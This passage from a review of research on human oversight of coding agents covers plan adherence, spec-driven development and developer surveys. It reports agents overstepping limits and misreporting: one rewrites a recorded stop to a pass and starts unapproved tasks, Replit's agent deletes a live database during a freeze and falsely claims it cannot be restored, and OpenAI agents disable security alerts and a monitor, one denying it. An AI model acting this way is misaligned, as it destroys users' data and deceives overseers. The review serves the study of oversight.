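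No person had approved any of the plans in this study, which is its main limit as evidence about plan approval. The plans were the same generic system-prompt instructions for every bug, and an agent might treat a specific plan that its user has just accepted quite differently. The models were also not the strongest of 2026, and stronger ones may follow plans more closely or have more reason to improve on them.

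### Plans that the agent wrote for the task

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) examines plans closer to those that people see in a planning mode. The agents wrote a plan for each task and then received it as text while they worked. They ran on three open-weight models from 2026 and were tested on household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and SWE-bench Verified. A run counted as following the plan if every step that the checking program could score appeared in the planned order, even if the agent took extra actions in between.

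| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Mind2Web | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| WebArena | 68% | 42% | 61% |

In most of these combinations, the agent dropped or reordered at least one step of the plan it had written in well over half of the runs.

Agents kept longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 39% of plans with four or five steps and 10% of plans with eight to ten. Much of that decline occurs because longer plans have more steps to lose, and losing one fails the whole plan. If the agent kept each step independently with the same probability, 39% would imply about 81% per step, and the agent would keep about 15% of nine-step plans, not far from the 10% observed. On ALFWorld the decline was sometimes much steeper. Gemma-4-26B kept 50% of plans with four or five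 steps and 5% of plans with six or seven, where a constant rate per step would give 36%.

These percentages depend on a judgment that people find difficult. When two people checked 100 ALFWorld runs, their agreement on whether a run had kept its plan was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement on individual actions was 0.99 for the four broad phases in the study by Liu and colleagues. Recognizing that an agent tested something is apparently much easier than judging whether it carried out "check the second drawer" as planned.

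Oota and colleagues also had a model rate the quality of the ALFWorld plans. The ratings barely correlated with task success (no correlation exceeded 0.18). This result is a reason not to have a model approve plans on a person's behalf, but a person who knows the task may judge plans better than this model did.

### Plans and limits that people set

There is little evidence on plans that a person approved. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) comes closest. It studies the records from nine pieces of work that the two researchers did with Claude Code, including a numerical solver, two book revisions and the paper itself. They had to approve the specification, the plan and the task list before the next stage could begin. A main agent then gave each task to a helper, with a list of files the helper was allowed to change. After each block of tasks, the main agent compared the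 project's files with an earlier inventory and was supposed to stop if it found a change that no task had declared.

The main agent reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Only one came from a helper, which had run a syntax check on its own initiative and left temporary files behind. Six came from the software that synchronised the folder with cloud storage, and one came from a test command. The main agent made the other three because Abdo and Brom had asked for or authorised them mid-run. People also cause departures from plans they have approved, and this workflow had no procedure for recording when they changed their minds.

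The checks stopped the work in only four of the 11 cases. In one of the others, the main agent recorded a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change it to a pass. The script changed the wrong line, so the record of the stop survived, but the work continued within minutes.

The clearest departure from an approved plan began when the main agent asked whether to keep the figures in a book chapter or replace them with openly licensed ones. Abdo and Brom's reply, about redoing "the changes related to the author, etc.", was ambiguous, but the main agent took it as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. A reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. The main agent edited them and started them within two minutes without asking, and the researchers later had the replacement reversed.

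These counts are probably too low, because the main agent kept the records and ran the checks on itself. Abdo and Brom found further undeclared changes in checks it had recorded as clean. The checks also covered only one folder, and helpers wrote some files elsewhere. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the file lists kept the helpers in bounds or they would have stayed there anyway.

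In a pilot experiment by Qu and colleagues, which Abdo and Brom cite, Claude Code running on the model GLM-4.6 did 76 tasks twice, once with a prompt that ended by stating what was and wasn't authorised, and once without that statement. The agent went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. A short list of exclusions in an approved plan might have a similar effect.

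*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared the instruction files in 268 software projects with 6,541 changes that agents had made there. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those they followed consistently and those they essentially never followed. An average compliance rate would hide this split, and following most of a plan doesn't help the user much if the agent always ignores one line of it.

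Pressure to finish makes violations more likely. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) describes tests in which agents could not complete the task within the rules. A harness that pushed them to keep going raised the share of runs with a violation from 38.9% to 68.8% across three open-weight models, and from zero to 27.1% in a commercial one. Violations were less common when a simulated or real user stayed engaged during the task. Persistence also improves results on long tasks, so developers have a reason to build it in. If a person approves an impossible plan and leaves, an agent built to persist may break the plan's limits before it reports that it can't finish.

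### Choices that the user never hears about

Some departures violate no written step, because the plan was silent on the point. An agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset may have made a reasonable choice, but the researcher would want to know about it. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench to test whether a second model, the monitor, can find such decisions and point to the evidence. It has three parts, each with 100 cases:

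- In one, the researchers removed requirements from a task description and the monitor had to find where the code had filled the gap. A missing rule on how to score unanswered questions, for example, could reverse a ranking of models.
- In another, they planted 500 changes that contradicted the documentation but passed the existing tests, such as replacing an exact-match score with a looser measure of similarity.
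- The last uses real sessions with coding agents in which the user later objected to something. The monitor sees only what came before the objection and has to identify the decision.

On the real sessions, the eight monitor models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases when they read the plain record. The range rose to 37% to 61% when Sun and colleagues organised the record into a graph that linked requests, actions and responses. For three of the monitors, the average with the plain record fell from 67% on the shortest third of sessions to 42% on the longest third.

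AgentMonBench doesn't measure how often agents make choices of this kind without telling anyone, because the researchers planted or selected every case. In the real sessions, users had noticed the decisions themselves and objected, so the data leaves out decisions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to find.

Sun and colleagues also added their method to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, a new method beat the baseline after a larger search for good settings than the baseline received, essentially the same problem as in the learning-rate experiment. In another, a failure during the run caused the agent to switch to a backup procedure that changed the random seeds. Codex disclosed none of the five problems to the user on its own, but disclosed all five with the added review. Five chosen cases can only illustrate the method, but the changed seeds are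 a departure that no reader of the plan could have foreseen.

### Incidents

The best-known incident happened in July 2025, when an agent from the software company Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, as Fortune (2025) reported, had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Screenshots quoted by SFist (2025) show that he had also told it to present all proposed changes before implementing them. After the deletion, the agent falsely told him that he couldn't restore the data.

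Neither report mentions an approved plan. The agent broke standing instructions, and the harness did not stop it. Replit's chief executive later promised both a planning-only mode and automatic separation of test databases from live ones. The separation addresses this failure more directly, because it would still apply if the agent ignored its plan. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence of the cause.

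In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to do more than they were asked, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent was working on a repair and turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team. Someone had told it not to send messages during an earlier search of old ones, and it applied that instruction to the alerts. The other agent was moving a program to a new system and removed the program's connection to a monitor so that the result would match a reference version. It then told the user that it hadn't removed the monitor.

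ABC News mentions no approved plan in either case. A plan might have helped in the second, if it had listed the monitor among the parts to be removed and someone had noticed. It would probably not have helped in the first, where the agent stretched an old instruction to cover a situation that came up later. OpenAI suggests the behaviour may be a "benign" form of excessive persistence, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

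Only one of these incidents, the replacement of figures in Abdo and Brom's book, clearly involved a plan that a person had approved. In the others, agents broke or stretched instructions, which suggests but does not establish that they would treat an approved plan the same way.

### Reminders and renewed approval

Repeating the plan to the agent is the easiest remedy. It helped all four models in the study by Liu and colleagues, and a harness can do it without involving the user. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a more selective version for tasks that an agent resumes after other work. The system stores earlier safety limits and puts those that apply to the resumed task back into the context. In the Replit case, though, the agent apparently had its instructions and acted against them, so a reminder might not have stopped it.

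Under renewed approval, a changed plan must be approved again like a new one. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a strict form for business software, in which each approval covers one execution and is valid only while the facts behind it stay the same. If a manager approves an invoice payment and somebody then blocks the supplier, the payment can't go through under the old approval. The same is true if the amount or recipient changes.

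Such exact conditions suit a payment better than an experiment, where small changes happen constantly. If the agent had to ask about each one, the user would soon be back to answering permission prompts. The review that Sun and colleagues added to Codex is more flexible. When the agent changes its approach, the review checks whether the change needs further checks, disclosure to the user or new approval. In the learning-rate experiment, renaming an output folder would need none of these, but cutting three seeds to one should go back to the researcher. However, a model decides which changes matter, and when Abdo and Brom's main agent faced such decisions, it mostly chose to carry on.

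### Comparing the plan with the trace

A program can also compare the plan with the trace, during the run or afterwards. This works well for anything countable, such as the number of seeds or the files the agent may change.

Comparing steps written in ordinary language is less reliable, as the low agreement between the two people in the study by Oota and colleagues shows. The study's checking program looks for missing or reordered steps but ignores extra ones, so it would pass a run that did everything in the plan and then deleted a database. A reviewer would need to look for unplanned actions separately.

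Abdo and Brom suggest, without having tested it, that software outside the agent should take the inventories, compare file contents and impose the stop. The agent could then neither continue past the stop nor rewrite the record.

### Plans enforced by software

The strongest remedy is a program that carries out the plan step by step and calls the model only for the work within each step, so the model cannot skip or reorder steps. Abdo and Brom cite a study of scientific software by Dhruv and colleagues in which some versions of a workflow limited the agents' rounds of work and review only through the prompt. One ran for 67 rounds against a limit of 30. In another version, the orchestrating program enforced the limits, and that version finished about as many files as a more elaborate workflow at a third of the cost per file.

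Oota and colleagues measured how enforcing a plan affects agents' success. The table compares agents that only received their plan as text with agents whose harness enforced it. One enforced version kept the original plan to the end, and the other could revise the remaining steps after each result.

| Benchmark and model | Plan as text | Enforced, fixed | Enforced, revisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% |
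| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B | 54.0% | 55.0% | 66.2% |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B | 15.3% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6-35B | 22.3% | 30.3% | 23.9% |
| SWE-bench, Gemma-4-26B | 12.6% | 24.7% | 17.0% |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6-35B | 33.8% | 36.4% | 31.5% |
| WebArena, Gemma-4-26B | 30.4% | 29.0% | 36.4% |

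A fixed, enforced plan did better than the same kind of plan given as text in seven of these nine comparisons, though sometimes by very little. On ALFWorld, where an agent has to search rooms for objects and can't know beforehand where they are, the ability to revise was worth another 3.5 to 11 percentage points. On SWE-bench, two of the three models did better with the fixed plan. So revising a plan helps when the agent learns something that the plan couldn't have contained, and can hurt when the model uses the freedom to wander. (Oota and colleagues report a much larger gain on ALFWorld, from 48% to 92%, but it comes from a design that carries out several plans and keeps the best attempt.)

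Agents lose more performance when the plan has to be complete before they have seen anything. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* applies this design to agents that operate ordinary software, to protect them from hostile instructions on the screen. A planner that never sees the screen writes the whole plan in advance, with a branch for every situation it expects. Instructions hidden in a web page can't add a step, because nothing on the page reaches the planner. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of the best unrestricted models, although some smaller models improved. An attacker could still use misleading content to send the agent down the wrong branch of the unaltered plan.

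A plan with branches also gives a person more to approve. They would have to check what the agent will do if a page fails to load, a price has changed or the machine is busy, though most of those branches will never run. A revisable plan is shorter, but the person approves only its first version. PLOVER, the desktop agent described earlier, asks the user to approve each revision, which works only if somebody is there to answer. If the researcher has gone home for the night and a colleague is using half of the machine, a fixed plan will wait or fail, and a revisable plan that needs her approval will wait until morning.

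## Case reports from specification-driven software projects

In spec-driven development, a person approves several documents, rather than one plan, before an agent writes any code. The practice barely existed before 2025. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, and that developers first added 99.7% of the files in 2025 or later. Most of the evidence about the practice comes from companies that make the tools, people describing their own projects, and a few small comparisons from 2026.

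### The four stages of Spec Kit

Spec Kit is GitHub's free set of commands and document templates for Claude Code and other coding agents. The user types a short description, and the agent drafts the documents. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* divides the work into four stages:

| Stage | What the agent produces | What the person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | A description of who will use the software, what they will do with it and what counts as success | Whether this is what she wants built |
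| Plan | A technical design that uses the technologies and limits she supplies | Whether it allows for real constraints, such as older systems or legal rules |
| Tasks | A list of small pieces of work that the agent can build and test separately | Whether anything is missing |
| Implement | Code, one task after another | Each change, as the agent finishes it |

The checks on the specification, the plan and the task list are a form of plan approval. During implementation, the person reviews results in small portions.

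GitHub tells Spec Kit users not to move on until they have validated the current stage. But they approve a stage just by running the next command, so someone who has only skimmed the specification can continue just as easily. Agarwal and colleagues compared the rules of several tools and found that Amazon's Kiro asks for approval between stages, while OpenSpec, the most common tool in their sample of 266 active projects, requires none.

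Requiring approval doesn't guarantee that a person has read the change. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study at a financial start-up that had begun requiring a second person to approve each change to its main code. Of the 263 changes that followed, 71 were approved only by an agent using the technical lead's account.

### A specification for photo uploads

Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, shows what the first document is for. A developer tells an agent, "Add photo sharing to my app." The agent has to guess a good deal, and the code may look fine while containing many decisions that the developer never made. Piskala's four-sentence specification settles several of them:

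| Question the request leaves open | Answer in the specification |
|---|---|
| Which file formats may users upload? | JPEG and PNG |
| How large may a photo be? | Up to 10 MB |
| Where does the app store it? | In Amazon's S3 storage service, under a name that starts with the user's ID |
| Who may delete it? | Only the person who uploaded it |
| Does the app shrink it? | Yes, to at most 1,024 pixels in either dimension |

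A tester can also check the answers later, for instance by uploading an 11 MB photo to see whether the app refuses it.

But the request was for photo sharing, and the specification doesn't cover who may see a photo. The agent would still have to choose whether to show photos to everyone, the user's friends or people with a link. A reader who checks the specification's four clear sentences could easily overlook this omission.

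The choice of S3 is a technical decision, which in Spec Kit belongs in the plan rather than the specification. Specifications often include such decisions. Agarwal and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 specifications, and estimated from the results that 77.6% of the specifications in their sample contained implementation details. These details give the reader more to check and go out of date when developers reorganise the code.

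### What happens to the specification afterwards

People use the term "spec-driven development" for quite different practices. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, separates three, and Piskala uses the same names:

- Spec-first: the team writes a specification to guide one piece of work and may discard it once the code exists.
- Spec-anchored: the team keeps the specification and updates it whenever the software's behaviour changes.
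- Spec-as-source: people edit only the specification, and a tool generates the code from it again after each change.

Suppose the team later wants to allow 20 MB photos. A spec-first team changes the code and may have no specification left to update. A spec-anchored team changes both the code and the specification. A spec-as-source team changes one number in the specification and regenerates the code. Its reviewer then has to trust or test everything the tool rewrote, while reviewers on the other teams could read a diff of a line or two.

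Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways that code can differ from its specification. If the specification sets a limit of 10 MB and the agent implements 20 MB, the agent has departed from the specification. If the team later decides on 20 MB and changes only the code, the specification is out of date. An automatic comparison can find the mismatch in either case, but a person still has to decide whether the code or the specification is wrong.

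A stale specification can be worse than none, because agents may rely on it. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment with 320 runs of two coding agents. When nobody had added a correction, the agents followed an out-of-date instruction file rather than the existing code in 90.1% of their choices.

It's hard to tell how many teams keep their specifications current. In the sample of 266 projects, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit (saved version), but many of these files describe a finished change and aren't meant to be updated. Among the OpenSpec files that are meant to stay current, 47% had a single commit. The counts also miss versions saved before a file was moved.

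Spec-as-source is the most ambitious of the three practices. Böckeler tried an early version of it in the Tessl Framework, which was then in private beta. Each specification corresponded to one code file, which carried a warning not to edit it. When she generated code several times from the same specification, the results differed, and she had to make the specification more and more precise to get repeatable code.

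A published specification can conflict with its own tests. *The Rise of Spec Driven Development* (2026) describes whenwords, a software library that consists of a specification and tests, with no code. One reader noticed that the specification called for rounding up in several cases, while three of the tests rounded down. An agent can't satisfy both, so whoever approves such a package needs to check the specification against the tests.

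### Böckeler's trials of three tools

Böckeler, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, tried Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl in September 2025. When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced a requirements document with four "user stories" (short statements of what a user wants and why) and a total of 16 acceptance criteria. She compared this to cracking a nut with a sledgehammer.

She tried to build a larger feature with Spec Kit, a window summarising data from an existing dashboard. The tool created many files for her to review, which repeated one another and the existing code. Some already contained code. She never finished the feature, and thought she could have built it with ordinary AI assistance in the time she spent running Spec Kit and reading its output. She wrote that she would rather review code than all these documents.

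This preference seems right for the bug. A fix of a few lines takes less time to read than 16 criteria, and an agent can redo it in minutes if it is wrong. The preference is less clearly right for the dashboard feature, because she was comparing an unfinished job with one she had only imagined.

Her trials also turned up errors that reading the documents more carefully would probably not have prevented. Spec Kit's agent researched the existing code and wrote notes on the classes (units of code) it found. It later treated those notes as a specification for new classes and generated them all again, creating duplicates. The notes were accurate, so a reviewer would have had no reason to object to them, but the duplicates would have appeared in the diff. In other cases, the agent followed instructions too eagerly, including an article of the "constitution", Spec Kit's file of principles that apply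 to every change.

To keep agents from overlooking existing code in this way, *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) adds automatic steps that examine the project before each stage and check each document against it. Over 128 runs on 32 features, the steps raised quality, as rated by a model, by 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The gain is small, and the comparison doesn't show whether specifications help, because the agents used them both with and without the extra steps.

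Böckeler is one experienced engineer who tried a few tasks, and she warned that the tools were changing quickly. Current models may follow long instructions more reliably than the ones she used. Her complaint about the amount of text has held up better, since other teams at her company were still making it in 2026.

### Two hours of generation and four days of testing

In *Spec-Driven Development with AI*, the software firm OrangeLoops describes how it built a mobile app and its server software in early 2026, using Spec Kit and Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The firm had existing project documents and its own code templates to start from.

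| Work | Tasks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the server software | 94 | 1 hour 6 minutes |
| Generating the mobile app | 101 | About 1 hour recorded |
| Applying the visual designs | Not given | About 4 hours |
| Testing, debugging, adding test data and senior review | Not given | 4 days |

The recorded hour for the mobile app covers only eight of its 12 phases, because the agent overwrote the files that contained the other timings. Even if the missing four had taken as long as the recorded eight, generating all the code would have taken about three hours.

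The most persistent fault was in authentication. The firm's template attaches a token to every request to prove who the user is, but the generated app left it out, so the server refused the app's requests. Fixing this took several rounds of manual changes. A person reading the specification could have prevented the fault only by noticing that the token wasn't mentioned, but anyone who ran the app would quickly see the failure.

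OrangeLoops added the visual designs after building the app. The agent copied their layout, but it didn't copy their fonts, colours and spacing until someone explicitly asked for these. OrangeLoops concluded that the designs should have been in the specification from the start.

The four days include debugging and adding data as well as reviewing results, and the firm didn't record human review separately. It also didn't report how long people spent reading the specification and the task lists, or which mistakes they found there. The account therefore shows that a lot of work remained even with a detailed specification, but not whether reading the specification saved any work.

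In another project, agents checked the work much more intensively before the first test. Abdo and Brom summarise a report by Abenhaim on restructuring code within a program of 717,725 lines. The agent refined its specification against the existing code 14 times, implemented it all at once, and then checked the code against the fixed specification 17 times. These 31 passes led to 201 corrections before a person ran the program, and nobody reviewed the generated code. The number of corrections is hard to interpret without knowing how many defects remained, or how many the agent would have introduced without a specification.

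Single cases have no comparison. OrangeLoops built its app once, so nobody knows how long the testing would have taken if its engineers had simply prompted the agent. A good template, an easy app or a skilled team could each explain a good outcome. Firms are also more likely to write about projects they finished, so published cases can't show how often the method fails. They can show that a particular failure is possible, such as an agent duplicating classes that it had described correctly in its own notes.

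### Detailed specifications or capable agents?

In its April assessment, Thoughtworks (2026) describes some teams that write detailed specifications and follow a defined workflow, and others that rely on increasingly capable agents and give them little structure.

The disagreement depends partly on what a specification is supposed to supply. Instructions for doing something the agent can't yet do well will become unnecessary as models improve. But even a better model can't work out something only the user knows, such as who may see a photo. The agent could ask, but then the user would be writing part of a specification by answering. This suggests that specifications should get shorter as agents improve, but not disappear.

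Thoughtworks' own teams had mixed results with Spec Kit. They used it mostly on existing systems, where unclear intentions and late discoveries cause much of the rework. One team worked through a specification, a plan and a task list before coding, and found problems earlier. But some teams kept adding background information until the instructions were so long that the agent's work got worse. Others complained of wordy documents and unnecessary defensive checks, and reduced these by changing the templates. Thoughtworks thought that experienced engineers benefited most. These are one consultancy's impressions, with no measurements.

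Thoughtworks rated spec-driven development "Assess", below "Adopt" and "Trial", in *Spec-driven development* (2025). The entry is no longer in the current edition, but Thoughtworks says it lacks the capacity to keep reviewing old entries, so the omission is not a verdict on the method.

### The waterfall objection

Böckeler doubts that spec-driven development should start with a lot of specification, and she argues that small, repeated steps have been the best way to stay in control of software. Her worry is similar to one about waterfall development, in which teams design the whole system before building any of it, so nobody can use an early version to work out what they want.

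GitHub replies that changing course is now easy because the team can update the specification, regenerate the plan and let the agent do the rest. Piskala adds that teams should build in small, tested increments and revise the specification if testing shows it was wrong.

This is a good answer to one of the problems with waterfall, the labour of rewriting code, since replacing an agent's code takes little effort. But someone still has to read the revised documents and test the new code, and an agent's faster writing doesn't reduce that work.

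Revising a document can also introduce defects. Abdo and Brom had a separate agent review each document in their own workflow. In the projects with surviving review reports, the agent's first review found that 15 of 20 documents had at least one defect serious enough to block the work. Six later reviews found such defects in revised documents in which the previous review had found none. The agent may have missed some of these defects in the earlier review, but a person who approved the earlier version would not have seen them either.

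How well the reply works therefore depends on the size of each step. A team is not doing waterfall if it specifies one feature, tries it and revises the specification. But specifying an entire product and testing it only when all the code exists is fairly close to waterfall, even if the whole cycle takes a week instead of a year.

### Comparisons of work with and without specifications

Studies across many projects don't rely on one firm's experience, but they have other problems. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, rated the specifications of 114 public projects on ten qualities, such as completeness and lack of ambiguity. In the best-rated third, bug fixes made up a median of 11.8% of commits, compared with 20.4% in the worst-rated third.

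The two groups had almost the same number of bugs per thousand lines of code (medians of 0.235 and 0.248, not a significant difference). The better-specified projects had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 for the others, and more than twice as many commits. More contributors can write better specifications and also catch more bugs, and the share of bug fixes falls if a project adds many features. Claudino and colleagues treat their results as hypotheses to test. All 114 projects used specifications, so the study can only compare good specifications with poor ones.

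One team compared working from specifications with direct prompting and described the results in a Reddit post that Agarwal and colleagues quote. The runs with specifications took about twice as long and used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that models process. After months of use, the team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code".

Results from automated tests are somewhat more favourable. *CodeSpec* (2026) describes a system in which agents work from specifications that a computer can run as checks. On 200 tasks that involved adding features to software, its pass rate was 49.9%. Claude Code reached 41.1% with the same underlying model, and the much simpler Mini-SWE-Agent reached 43.4%. The systems were closer in the number of tasks they fully solved, with 28 for CodeSpec, 23 for Claude Code and 25 for Mini-SWE-Agent. CodeSpec also cost more per task. The systems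 differ in more than their use of specifications, and no person approved any of the specifications.

InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* reports an attempt to find out why writing a specification first might help. On ten kinds of small programming task, models succeeded 59% of the time when they wrote code directly and 92% when they wrote a specification first. Models told to think through the difficult cases without writing a specification did about as well (95%), so most of the benefit on easy tasks seems to come from thinking before coding.

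On a harder task, a banking service with 20 rules, a weak model had a pass rate of 23.8% both when it wrote code directly and when one prompt asked for a specification followed by the code. The rate rose to 45% when the model wrote the specification first, then started afresh and wrote the code from it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, with only about four runs per method, and the better method also had the advantage of a second pass. A strong model, which already did well, gained only about two percentage points.

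The same study also tested whether an approved specification helps people review the finished code. Five software reviewers each examined two AI-written banking services, one with the approved specification and designs and one with only a description of the service's commands. They couldn't run the code. The services contained 21 known departures from the specification, 11 in one and 10 in the other.

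| Measure | With the specification | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of departures found | 52.5% | 51.8% |
| Findings tied to a named requirement | 81% | 0% |
| Average time | 48 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The reviewers found about half of the departures whether or not they had the specification, but took almost twice as long with it. In 90 further reviews, language models found about 38% of the departures, also with or without the specification.

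InfoQ presents the difference in the table's second row as the main benefit, because a finding tied to an approved requirement is easier to defend and hand over to someone else. But its size means little, since reviewers without a specification had no requirements to name. Their repeated comments that they couldn't tell whether some behaviour was intended are more informative.

Five people are too few for firm conclusions. The article gives a p-value of 0.043 for the difference in time, but an exact two-sided version of its test can't produce a p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs, so the 0.043 must come from an approximation.

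The choice of banking probably also made the specification look less useful for finding errors. An experienced reviewer doesn't need a specification to know that a transfer shouldn't create money or overdraw an account. In the photo app, however, nobody could tell from the code alone that a 20 MB limit was wrong, because the right limit is whatever the team decided.

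## Interviews, surveys and usage records of developers at work

Developers at work decide for themselves how much of an agent's plan, actions and output to read. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about those decisions. All 17 used agents at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so the agents were weaker than today's.

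### Four forms of oversight

| Form | What the developers did | A difficulty they described |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Listed things the agent may not delete, banned certain code libraries, wrote standing instructions for the project | Feeling that they still had little control |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent, split the task into small pieces, sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves | Not knowing how much detail the agent needed |
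| Monitoring | Watched the agent's actions and stopped it when it went wrong | Getting the agent back on track |
| Later review | Read the diff, ran tests, asked another model for an opinion | Understanding large amounts of code they hadn't written |

Joint planning includes more than plan approval, and later review is the review of results. The division into four partly reflects the interviewers' questions about what people did before, during and after a run.

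The developers talked most about reviewing results afterward and rarely monitored an agent as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. One developer found that correcting an agent midway didn't work and had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Some developers noticed trouble only because a run was taking unusually long.

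### Why developers plan first

One developer had learned not to leave an agent alone on a large project. The agent made an important technical decision in one part, forgot it, and made a different one hours later, so the parts didn't fit together. Another developer made plans because changing a design is easier than changing code. A third often knew several workable approaches and wanted the agent to use a particular one.

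Planning also made the later review easier. The developers split work into pieces they could test separately, so each piece changed fewer files. The invented example with imperfect reviewers leaves out this benefit, because in it reviewing a result takes 15 minutes whether or not anyone has read the plan. If planning shortened that review to 12 minutes, the time saved would make up for the three minutes spent on the plan.

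For *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) surveyed 242 developers in August and September 2026, 171 of whom used coding agents at least monthly. The survey asked how they would like to work with an agent, even if they rarely managed it. For three of the respondents, a plan was partly a way to get time away from the agent. One wanted to agree with the agent on the problem and the solution, let it implement the solution alone, and then review the result. Another wanted a plan "that I can confidently hand off to the agent". The third preferred to state the outcome and the fixed constraints, then leave the agent to work and see only a few important decisions at checkpoints.

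Agent users were more likely to want to work closely with the agent on unfamiliar tasks. For a familiar change that was easy to check, 34% preferred continuous collaboration to a clean division of labour, compared with 78% for work on an unfamiliar part of the system where mistakes would be hard to see.

Ververs and colleagues also quote the programmer Simon Willison, who wrote in 2025 that code takes much less effort to review if it started from your own specification. This doesn't necessarily contradict the small test in which five reviewers took almost twice as long when they had a specification, because they had to read it during the review, whereas Willison was describing someone who had already worked it out.

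### Reading code that an agent wrote

One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues wanted to make a very small change to code an agent had written, something like a font size, and spent quite a while working out where to make it. Another compared reviewing an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting. A reviewer has to reconstruct why a function is there and what else depends on it, which its author would remember.

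When an agent fixes one fault, it may also change code that was already right, so the developers felt they had to review everything again. If a full review takes 15 minutes, two rounds of corrections bring the total review time to 45 minutes. A diff between successive versions would shorten the later reviews, but only for reviewers who trust their first review.

How much people read also depended on what the code was for. One developer approved every line of code that went into a larger system, because colleagues made decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how it worked. Another built many prototypes for demonstrations, didn't care about their design, and was happy to let the agent "run wild". That approach seems reasonable if the team actually throws the prototype away.

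Some developers also find reviewing dull. A respondent to the survey by Ververs and colleagues wrote that judging an agent's work soon gets boring, to the point where "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works".

In that survey, 86% of agent users thought that a person should, mainly or alone, judge whether a change is ready to ship. To review a change for gaps, risks and problems, 36% favoured the person, 36% favoured the agent and 28% wanted both about equally. At least a fifth of users therefore wanted a person to decide whether to ship based on a review done mainly by an agent. The sample was not representative (63% of those who gave a country worked in Germany), so the exact percentages mean little.

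### Tests and plans as substitutes for reading

Many of the interviewed developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. One had agents run the agreed tests and show the results, which are quicker to check than the code. Another said nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the specification required. People would then focus on an earlier stage, much as they do in spec-driven development, but this depends on the tests covering everything that matters.

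Five of the 17 developers also treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One looked at the plan, objected if something seemed wrong, and didn't care what the agent did in between. However, Oota and colleagues found that agents kept to their own plans in only 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. Some of the departures were probably harmless, but someone who has read only the plan can't tell which.

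The third shortcut was skimming, and the fourth was trusting the agent with unfamiliar work. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Most respondents to the later survey said they wanted to be closely involved in unfamiliar work, but wanting to be involved doesn't give them the knowledge to judge the code.

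Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since agents produce more than anyone can read. That is fair, but necessary shortcuts can still miss errors.

### A survey of permission decisions

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions and oversight. Respondents could choose more than one way of supervising an agent:

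| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

Approving a plan is not among these practices, so the figures can't show how common it is.

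How closely people watched an agent depended on the circumstances. About 70% watched more closely when the work was important or risky, and 32% relaxed after an agent had proved reliable. Lack of time, tiredness or too much information led 42.1% to sometimes read less of the agent's reasoning or skip it. One interviewee said that with a three-hour deadline, they would read nothing, test whether the software worked and ship it.

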